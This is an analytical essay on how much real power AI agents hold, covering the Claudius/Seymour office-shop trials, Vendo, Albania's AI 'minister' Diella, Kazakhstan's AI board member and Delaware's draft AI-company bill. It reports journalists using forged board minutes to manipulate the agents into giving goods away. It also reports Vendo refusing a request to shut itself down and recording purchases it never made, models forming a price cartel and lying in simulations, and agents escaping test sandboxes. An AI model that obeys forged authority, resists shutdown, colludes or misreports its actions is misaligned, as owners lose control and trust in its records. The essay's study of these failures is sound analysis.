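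Even the fall in discounts may have had little to do with Seymour. During the same phase, Anthropic improved the models and the instructions, and let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic partly credits the better instructions with curbing unwise discounts. It did not run a comparison shop that had the same improvements but no chief executive. The shops began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour.

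A simple procedure seems to have helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic date. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters".

The likely reason is that the procedure brought in outside facts, such as a supplier's price. Seymour mostly gave a second opinion from the same model.

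### A superior with the same blind spots

One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

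A human chief executive might have wondered why an office snack shop was trading in onion futures and asked a lawyer, though many human managers would not have known about the Onion Futures Act either. Seymour was as enthusiastic as Claudius. Anthropic says Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two ran on the same underlying model.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the shopkeeper accepts a bad request, and *r* the chance that the superior then approves it. The chance that the request gets past both is

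*p* × *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that the shopkeeper and its superior would each accept one bad request in five on their own. If their mistakes are unrelated, the superior approves 20 per cent of the bad requests the shopkeeper accepts (*r* = 0.2), and only 4 per cent of all bad requests get through. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the superior approves every bad request the shopkeeper accepts (*r* = 1), and 20 per cent get through, as many as with no superior. Seymour's approval rate of eight in nine is not an estimate of *r*, because some of the requests were probably reasonable, such as a refund for an item that never arrived.

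The agents could also lead each other astray. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that Seymour and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". One topic listed in the episode notes for *Reality*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, is why systems of several agents can drift back into behaving like helpful assistants. That drift would defeat the purpose of a strict superior, and Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems.

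Human superiors also share weaknesses with their staff, especially when they rose through the same department. Seymour's refusals suggest that two copies of a model can behave differently when one is told to be strict, and Anthropic fixed some of Seymour's faults, including the nightly conversations, with firmer instructions. The company did not report trying a chief executive that ran on a different model, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the shared model and how much from Seymour's poor instructions. Still, an organisation that puts one agent in charge of another should not count the superior as a second check until it has tested whether the superior catches what the subordinate misses.

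### Orders from people without authority

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that person to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ people, Claudius replied that the AI chief executive, Seymour, would have to approve the job anyway. But Seymour could not have validly approved it unless somebody had given Seymour the power to hire.

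Claudius also failed to recognise the limits of other people's power. When Anthropic held a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted the claim. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The project's overseers had to restore Seymour as chief executive.

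The Wall Street Journal tried the shop in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The Journal's Joanna Stern wrote an account of the trial, which the Greek news outlet To Vima carries. The trial began with an older version of Claudius and no chief executive. According to Globes' Hebrew version of the article, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a human at first had to approve each order, and later Claudius could make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000.

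Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them made up a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It could change the prices on the shop's touch screen directly, so the decision took effect without anyone else having to act.

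Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and then gave it away (the newspaper got it back and returned it). The console costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit did not work. By then the shop had lost more than $1,000.

After a week Anthropic supplied a newer version of Claudius, with Seymour in charge. Seymour ended the free offers, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. A reporter then produced forged records of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and told the shop to stop selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two discussed it, Seymour gave in, and everything was free again.

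This failure differed from the discounts. An employee who haggles with Claudius is using influence, and the remedy is a shopkeeper that bargains harder. The reporter needed both agents to believe that someone above them had already settled the matter, so she did not have to convince them that free snacks were good for business. In Parsons's comparison of power with money, the board's decision was a forged banknote. An agent that respects authority is a good target for such forgery because it obeys orders it believes are valid.

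Seymour was meant to protect the shop against such tricks, but it learned of the supposed decision from Claudius, which already believed it. Claudius could refer a doubtful customer to Seymour, but the forged decision appeared to come from Seymour's own superiors. To check it, the agents needed to ask the people at Anthropic or Andon Labs who had set up the shop.

A grant of authority offers little protection in these conditions. It could have named Seymour as the only one allowed to change prices and listed who could overrule Seymour. But as long as the agents accepted unverified claims to be one of those people, anyone in the Slack channel with a plausible story could in practice overrule Seymour too. It also becomes harder to hold the right people accountable, because a record that "the board" ordered free snacks attributes the order to people who never gave it.

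Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had accumulated more instructions and conversation than it could keep track of. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in its models, added that the model in the shop had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers the public. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, later systems could do better. But even an agent with a perfect memory would need some way to find out whether a board exists and has met, which requires a technical check on where orders come from.

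People also obey forged orders, as when an accounts clerk pays an invoice after a fake email from the boss. A suspicious clerk can ask the boss in person. The agents could check on Slack, but the people making the false claims were also writing to them there.

### Results from 2026

A later test seemed to go better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. One editor sent a forged letter that claimed official approval for a request, and Vendo rejected it.

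Lichtenberg tells this story right after listing requests for firearms and marijuana, and Petersson was relieved that illegal goods were not easy to get from an AI. Vendo may therefore have objected to the goods rather than the letter. Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items even in the first phase, when it gave away almost anything else. A forged order for something harmless, such as twice as many bottles of water, would have been a better test of whether Vendo could recognise a false claim of authority.

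Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. If that employee had no authority over Vendo, the refusal was correct. But if Vendo would have refused its owners too, they could not rely on taking back their power by telling it to stop. An agent that cannot verify orders may obey an impostor or refuse an owner, and making it more suspicious makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

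Overloaded with dozens of requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. A superior that relied on Vendo's notes, as Seymour relied on Claudius's messages, would have believed the supplies were on their way.

Petersson told Fortune that after a year he did not think humans could do much better than the AI at running Anthropic's vending machine. He offered no figures, and his company sells this kind of work.

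The newest models seem less soft in simulations. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports on Vending-Bench 2, in which Andon Labs has models run an imaginary vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. It also organised a price cartel when competing with other agents, and deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers. LampLighter (2026), in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, cites a July TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded in the same simulation.

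Some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest, so the results show some resistance to being cheated. But these suppliers quote bad prices and do not claim to be the agent's boss, so the results do not show whether the agent would resist a false claim of authority. The cartel also suggests that a model can become tougher with customers without getting better at respecting the limits on its power, since no shop owner could lawfully authorise price-fixing.

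Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people use agents to run their organisations. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list.

### From a snack shop to a large organisation

The people who defeated Claudius were doing what Anthropic wanted. Petersson says in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that failures are fine because they show how far away full automation is. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) lists the losses as an AI incident, but a test that invites people to break a system shows how it can fail, not how often it would fail among ordinary colleagues. The shop's results improved partly because Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

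The stakes were also unusually low. Journalists who were getting free snacks had little reason to report the forged board decision, whereas bank employees might report a forged order to waive a customer's debts. But someone who forged such an order would have far more to gain, and would try to hide it from colleagues.

A shop with two agents and a refrigerator also cannot show how authority would work across many departments. A large company has finance staff, lawyers and auditors who might notice a false order that Seymour missed. If the company replaced them with agents running on one model, the agents might all miss it. Anthropic had warned after the first phase that agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. A large company also has hundreds of managers who change jobs, go on leave and stand in for one another, so its agents would have to recognise many more genuine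 orders than Claudius did.

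## AI appointed to office in Albania and Kazakhstan

In September 2025 the Albanian government gave an AI system the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence. A month later Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced an AI board member with a vote. Neither title alone establishes that anyone has to carry out the system's decisions. By contrast, when Anthropic made the AI agent Seymour Cash chief executive of a snack shop, the title came with power because Anthropic also made another agent, Claudius, follow Seymour's instructions.

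### What the Albanian decrees created

Diella ("sun" in Albanian) began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new government. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature*, he said it would be entrusted with all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts.

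The president's decrees, however, gave Diella no job. The first, dated 12 September 2025, appointed Rama, and the second appointed his cabinet three days later. As AI World translates it, Article 2 of the first decree makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The second contains a similar clause. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was missing from the list of 16 cabinet members. The clause on Diella does not mention tenders, limits or an end date, so it is not a grant of power in the sense used here.

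It is less clear who would answer for a tender that went wrong. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This may not contradict the decrees, since responsibility for setting up a system is different from responsibility for awarding a particular contract.

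Diella also seems not to meet the constitution's requirements for ministers. DW reads Article 100 as requiring every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert it interviewed, argues that a minister has to be accountable to citizens and that an algorithm cannot be.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out both clauses. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers because only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

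Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out three obstacles to the opposition's challenge. The opposition had used a procedure for reviewing general rules, but the clauses it challenged applied only to the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The rules on who may hold office did not apply, because the decrees had not appointed Diella to an office.

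The government was able to keep Diella because the court did not consider it a minister in law. The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. According to a passage of the ruling quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it also lacks the features of a ministry, such as an organisational structure and separate assets.

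ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court never ruled on whether Diella's title of minister was constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought it should have. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they argued in their dissent that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, so presenting Diella as one is more than a choice of image.

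The dissenters have a point even if Diella has no legal power, because a decision can bind in practice without a legal basis. A procurement officer who receives a message from "the minister" may act on it without checking whether the sender holds any office, much as Claudius accepted the forged board decision. In November, after the ruling, 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) still called Diella a minister in its report on Diella's video presentation of the government's procurement reform.

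The court did set out principles for future use. It said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that the official remains responsible for whatever they do through the tool. This resembles the Australian statutes that treat a program's decision as the minister's own. For a tender, the responsible person would presumably be whoever the procurement law empowers to award the contract, who may not be Rama. The court also wanted a clear legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

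One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped at the first obstacle, since the opposition had not raised the other two questions. He warned that addressing them might prevent people from raising them later, because courts generally do not reopen decided questions.

### What Diella has decided

The best evidence suggests that Diella had not decided any tenders by November 2026. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September that the project was still in development. Staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, ABC Color reports. In a November speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

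Other sources are harder to fit into this account. Digital Watch's *Diella 2.0 set to deliver 83 new AI assistants* claims that Diella already oversees certain state technology contracts, but Kashta was in a better position to know. The Constitutional Court called Diella a tool for processing data in tenders, which probably describes its purpose rather than its current use. The launch date is also uncertain. In October, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) said that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had promised AI in procurement "within autumn". The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as autumn of the following year, which is more plausible if the government has not built the system yet.

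Diella began its most tangible work before it became a minister. According to the government's website, quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the chatbot had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carry its digital seal. If a bank or a school accepts a sealed certificate as proof of identity, the seal may have more practical effect than the ministerial title. But the seal would give Diella little power if the portal only copies facts from a public register, because Diella would then have no discretion over what the certificate says.

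Diella's announced role has also shrunk since 2025, when it was going to make every tender decision. According to the agency's summary of Rama's November 2026 presentation, technology will support each stage while humans keep making the decisions. Rama also introduced a second AI system, Gjoni, for some procurement processes. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he acknowledged a change from the original idea, in that people with concerns will be able to check the whole process by hand.

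### Deciding a tender without a title

Software can have power over tenders even if a human makes the final decision. Rama said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. He also said it was being prepared to offer algorithmic solutions for every stage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract goes to the bid with the most points out of 100. Up to 60 points are for price and up to 40 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and any other bid gets

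60 × (lowest price ÷ its own price).

Software scores the quality.

| | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | €1.0 million | 60.0 | 24 | 84.0 |
| **Firm B** | €1.1 million | 54.5 | 32 | 86.5 |

Firm B wins, but if the software had given it 29 points for quality instead of 32, its total would have been 83.5 and Firm A would have won. If the committee must use the software's scores and choose the highest total, it can only add up the numbers and sign the award, so the software has power even without a title. The software has only influence if the committee may rescore the bids and has the time and information to do so.

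A specification can determine who wins even earlier. If it requires bidders to have delivered ten similar projects, it excludes newcomers before anyone scores their bids, and the official who signs the award may never hear of them. Finding out whether Diella has power once the new system is running would require checking who can change a specification or a score, and how often they do.

### Bribery and control

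Rama's main argument for Diella is that it "doesn't take bribes", a remark to the BBC that Jago News quotes. Software can also apply the same criteria to every bid, whereas a human evaluator may favour a friend's company. These are good reasons to take some discretion away from evaluators, especially in a country where the European Commission regularly criticises public procurement in its annual reports.

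A company that can no longer bribe a tender evaluator can try to bribe whoever configures the software. That person can distort every tender by changing the scoring rule, while a corrupt evaluator can distort only the tenders they handle. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, warns that the system makes corruption possible on a new scale.

The corruption investigation at AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, lends this worry some support. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets.

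None of this shows that Diella is corrupt. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. Supporters could cite the case as a reason to take tender decisions away from people. But the accused ran the agency that develops and manages Diella. Alfapress, relaying *New York Times* reporting, raises the question of whether someone could program such a system to ignore certain evidence of corruption. In the same article, a Dr Hoxhaj replies that only time will tell, and that the government has not interfered with the investigation. That is an encouraging sign about the prosecutors' independence, but an insider could alter a scoring rule without leaving physical evidence such as a box of cash.

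Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An incorruptible evaluator would not have protected him. The allegation suggests that appeals worried the people behind the scheme, which is a reason to keep appeals available however bids are scored.

Rama has figures showing that procurement was already improving. Tenders without prior publication or competition fell from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and only 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. If Diella has not yet decided any tenders, it cannot have caused this improvement. The figures also would not reveal a tender in which several companies bid after agreeing who would win.

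Critics also object that there is nobody to question about Diella's decisions. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, calls Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and wants a named person to be legally responsible for what it decides. Checking the process by hand would partly meet this objection, since a losing bidder could spot a wrong price or a missing document. It would help less with a quality score, such as 24 out of 40, unless someone had to explain the score.

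### A vote on a Kazakh board

A vote on Samruk-Kazyna's board may be a stronger claim to power than Diella's title. The fund holds the Kazakh state's stakes in many large companies, and a board makes binding decisions by counting votes, as the electorate does in Parsons's example.

But the system shares in that power only if its vote legally counts. Company law or the fund's rules would have to allow something other than a person to vote. If they do not, the system's vote is only advice to the board, and a resolution that passed by that one vote might be open to challenge.

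Even a valid vote may rarely change anything. Suppose a board decides by simple majority and has 2*k* members besides the AI system. The system's vote is decisive only when the others split evenly. If each of them independently supports a proposal with probability *p*, the chance of an even split is

C(2*k*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^*k*

where C(2*k*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* members vote in favour. With six other members who are as likely to vote for as against, the chance is about 31 per cent. If each supports nine proposals in ten, it falls to about 1.5 per cent. Real directors talk to each other before they vote, so the formula is only a rough guide, but on a board that usually agrees, the system would have more effect by persuading the others than by voting. That would be influence, and an adviser without a vote could have just as much of it.

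The October 2025 announcement therefore shows that the system has a formal role, but not how much power the role carries. Minutes showing that the system's vote decided a resolution, together with the legal provision that allowed the vote, would be good evidence of power, but other directors' praise for its analysis would not.

Who configures the system matters as much as the vote. A board is supposed to supervise the fund's managers, but if those managers write the system's instructions and choose which documents it reads, they gain some control over a vote on their own performance. A human director can also be too close to management, but can refuse an instruction and tell the other directors about it. Managers who can edit the system's instructions shortly before a meeting may not risk being refused or reported in this way.

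## Delaware's proposal for companies managed by an AI

A draft bill in the American state of Delaware would let an AI agent manage an entire company that has no directors or staff. By comparison, the AI system on Samruk-Kazyna's board has one vote among several, and Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that even this breaches national law, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because many companies have their legal home there, including 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

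### The draft bill

A subcommittee of Delaware's AI Commission presented the draft bill in June 2026. By late October the full Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027. The bill would impose a tax, so three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

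The June text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), calls the new form an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC has a single owner, the "member", who supplies the capital and designates an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the business and must document every action it takes. The AIC can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It may carry on any lawful business except banking. (Delaware Public Media gives the exception as financial services, but the text is narrower, and the subcommittee names financial technology among the fields it wants to include.)

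The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The AIC must hold a minimum amount, set by Delaware's Secretary of State, in cash or near-cash assets, and its total assets must exceed its debts plus that minimum. It must also have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts on time.

In return, the member is generally not liable for what the AIC owes. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" here also covers people who did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

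The draft also addresses what to do when the law requires a state of mind and none can be found, the problem that divided the judges in *Pintarich*. It presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. An agent trained on a large part of the internet might therefore count as knowing almost anything, which would help people who sue an AIC.

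AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from particular rules. They could deal only with other organisations, so a shop like Luna's, which sells to individuals, could not take part. Before doing business with another organisation, an AIC would have to tell it who the AIC's member is, that the member has limited liability, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and how to complain.

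Each test may last up to 24 months and the sandbox may last 30, so only participants who start in the first six months can test for the full 24 months. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The final report on the trial is due up to six months after the last test ends. Legislators may therefore have to decide on an extension before they see the report, and the duty to write the report could expire before it is finished.

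Some descriptions of the proposal include a safeguard that the June text lacks. Fasken reports that each AIC must have limits encoded in its AI, which must check every planned activity against them. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, attributes the limits and checks to the compliance system of Norm Ai, a company that is helping Delaware develop the framework. The committee that runs the sandbox could require them for admission, but the draft does not oblige it to.

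### Who delegates and who can stop the agent

The member delegates power to the agent, and two documents together serve as the grant of that power. A public certificate names the member and describes the purpose of the business, and an operating agreement summarises the agent's structure, abilities and training. These documents provide a much fuller record than Albania's decrees on Diella.

The required limits restrict the kind of business, not its scale. An agent managing a packaging company could spend $400 or $400,000 on boxes without leaving the stated purpose. The operating agreement could probably cap spending, since the agent must comply with it. But the agreement cannot change the rule that the agent manages the company, so a clause reserving every important decision for the member might be invalid. The member can replace the underlying model without amending the agreement if the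 summary stays accurate. If the summary is vague enough, an AIC could change models as often as Luna did.

Taking the power back is easier. The member can dissolve the AIC at any time and must have the technical means to shut the agent down. The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC's dissolution if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The member can appeal only to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary chairs and whose ten voting members include two of the Secretary's appointees. Creditors and the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC.

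The proposal is less complete on answerability. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so the AIC could sue a careless member only if that member brought the case. The Secretary of State may inspect the agent's records, but a supplier has no right to an explanation of a decision without going to court. Fasken also asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Vendo recorded purchases it had not made, which shows that an agent's records can be wrong even when nobody suspects it of hiding anything.

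### When losses exceed the capital

Suppose an AIC resells packaging (the figures here are invented). Its minimum capital is $100,000, and the member has paid in $250,000. The agent orders $400,000 of boxes on credit, but they turn out to be the wrong size for the AIC's customers and are worth only $50,000.

| | Before the order | After delivery | After the boxes lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash** | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
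| **Boxes** | $0 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total assets** | $250,000 | $650,000 | $300,000 |
| **Debt to the supplier** | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Debt plus minimum capital** | $100,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The AIC now has $300,000 and owes $400,000. If it were an ordinary limited liability company, the supplier would normally bear the $100,000 shortfall.

The draft gives the supplier a better claim. The member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC's assets must exceed its debt plus the minimum, so the member would owe it slightly more than

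$400,000 + $100,000 − $300,000 = $200,000.

On this reading, the AIC could then pay the supplier in full. The member would get back only what was left, about $100,000, when the AIC closed.

A duty to make up every loss is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the bill. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC would protect its owner from the entity's debts like any limited liability company. But a member with this duty has almost no limit on its liability while the AIC is running. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a business law blogger, also questions whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection.

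The member might still avoid paying by dissolving the AIC as soon as the boxes lose value. The draft limits claims made against the member after dissolution to what the member received from the winding up, which here would be nothing. The supplier could argue that the duty to add capital arose before the dissolution, and a court would have to decide which rule prevails.

The member might also be unable to pay. Only organisations can apply to the sandbox, so the member could be a limited liability company whose owners need not pay its debts. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital, but the draft does not clearly require them to keep it. If the member is insolvent, the supplier still bears the $100,000 loss.

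### Judgement that directors must keep

Company law relies on more than money to make managers careful. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Directors may delegate tasks and use AI, but according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they remain responsible for exercising informed, independent judgement.

A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on information from others, as *AI In The C-Suite* explains. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that this protection presupposes that someone is accountable for the information. A board can question an accountant, who has professional duties and a career to protect, but the raw output of an AI tool comes with no such assurance.

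However, Delaware courts seldom hold directors liable for poor supervision. According to *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, the courts require a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. A board that received regular reports on its AI and sometimes asked questions would probably avoid liability.

South Africa's Companies Act requires directors to act in good faith, in the company's best interests, and with reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they can be personally liable if they do not. In a 1980 case, *Fisheries Development Corporation v Jorgensson*, the court accepted that directors may rely on information from others, but only if they consider it properly and exercise their own judgement. The King V Code, which sets out standards for South African boards, requires clear accountability for the effects of AI and a way for humans to override it. Elani Vogel, a forensics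 manager quoted in Bizcommunity's *King V and the Companies Act*, concludes that directors cannot appoint an "AI director" to replace their oversight.

The same article cites researchers who argue that South African directors may delegate their duties only to a natural or juristic person, and that an AI is neither. But an AIC would be a legal entity, so a board that hired one might satisfy this rule even though no human made the AIC's decisions. The duty to exercise independent judgement would be harder to avoid, because the directors would still have to assess whatever the AIC recommended.

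An AIC has no board to perform that duty. The member's duty of care might require some supervision, but the draft does not require the member to review any particular decision.

### An AI among human directors

Zhaoyi Li's article *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposed a smaller role for AI. As Heminway (2026) explains in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Li would let AI systems serve as independent directors, as a minority on a mostly human board. Li hopes they would reduce weaknesses of boards, such as directors who are too close to the managers they supervise. Her ideal is a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool".

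Most company statutes would have to change, because they require directors to be natural persons. Li also suggests a minimum number of human directors, term limits for AI directors, and a right for shareholders to sue them.

Li responds to several objections, including biased training data, opaque reasoning, and the risk that human directors will defer to the AI too readily. Heminway still would not recommend such a director to any board, but she asks how different it would be from the public AI tools that directors already consult. The main difference is that directors can ignore a chatbot's advice, while an artificial director's vote counts even if the AI persuades nobody else.

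The right to sue an artificial director would be of little use if the director owned nothing. Li builds on a proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson for firms that provide board services. If such a firm supplied the AI, shareholders could claim damages from the firm, which would also risk its reputation.

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, considers a more distant possibility, in which AI becomes self-aware and the law lets it serve as a director or manager in its own right. Delaware does not need to settle whether that will happen, because its draft gives legal personality to the company rather than the agent. Li's argument also gives the draft little support, since her safeguards depend on human directors who can outvote the AI.

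### Whether a new kind of company is needed

The proposal's best-known advocates are John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that trying to prohibit it would fail. They argue that a legal form would give injured parties a defined entity to claim against, and they expect that without one the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

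Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told its members in June that AI agents were already making transactions with no clear party accountable when things went wrong. This seems overstated for agents that work for an identifiable business, because an injured party can usually sue the business. Technical.ly makes the similar point that a limited liability company operated by an AI would have to obey the law like any other, and that courts could order it to pay damages.

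The argument is stronger for agents whose owners are unknown. But the sandbox admits only organisations that identify themselves and put up capital, so someone who wants to run an anonymous agent offshore is unlikely to apply.

Legal certainty is a better reason for legislation. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay and a co-author argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez thought in 2025 that an AI probably could not *form* a limited liability company in Delaware, because state rules assume human involvement at various points. Businesses would benefit from knowing what is allowed, but the legislature could clarify this without creating a new liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, expects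 the shield to be "overly generous" and sees no well-developed reason for it. Under the June text, its generosity depends largely on how courts interpret the duty to add capital.

Critics also worry about deterrence. Fasken points out that human managers have a conscience and fear losing their jobs, reputations or liberty. State representative Frank Burns thinks that protecting owners will encourage them to use riskier models. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, replies that its members spent a lot of time on protecting people in Delaware. The ban on dealing with individuals protects many of the people an AIC might otherwise harm, but not all of them, since a business that buys faulty parts from an AIC could sell those parts on to the public.

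Some legislators have become more cautious because AI agents have escaped from test environments. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Callahan replies that those were technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's is a legal one, and likens the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox also depends on technical control. Although the Secretary of State can revoke an AIC's permission at once, this will not stop an agent that the member cannot shut down.

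Delaware also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". James Comer, the Republican who chairs the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer in October that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts. Meyer responded by pointing out that the letter came close to an election.

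A state may reasonably want more revenue, but the Secretary of State would promote the new form, administer the trial and chair the committee that reports on it. An independent evaluator could compare AICs with ordinary limited liability companies whose human managers use the same agents. If the ordinary companies found suppliers and insurance just as easily, Delaware would have little reason to make the new form permanent. The June draft does not provide for such a comparison.

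## How to tell whether an AI's decision is binding

An agent managing a Delaware AIC would make binding decisions because the company would have nobody else to make them. In most organisations, it is harder to tell whether a system's decisions are binding. The system's title is weak evidence, and a human signature may add nothing to what the software produced. It is more informative to look at what people can do about an output once they receive it.

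The table compares decisions from the seven cases. "Nobody acts" means that no person does anything after the system produces its output. The last column leaves out the courts, which could overturn many of these decisions.

| Decision | Who implements it | May they refuse? | What happens if nobody acts | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Luna's rota** | Shop staff | No, though Luna rarely enforced it | The rota stands | Luna or Andon Labs |
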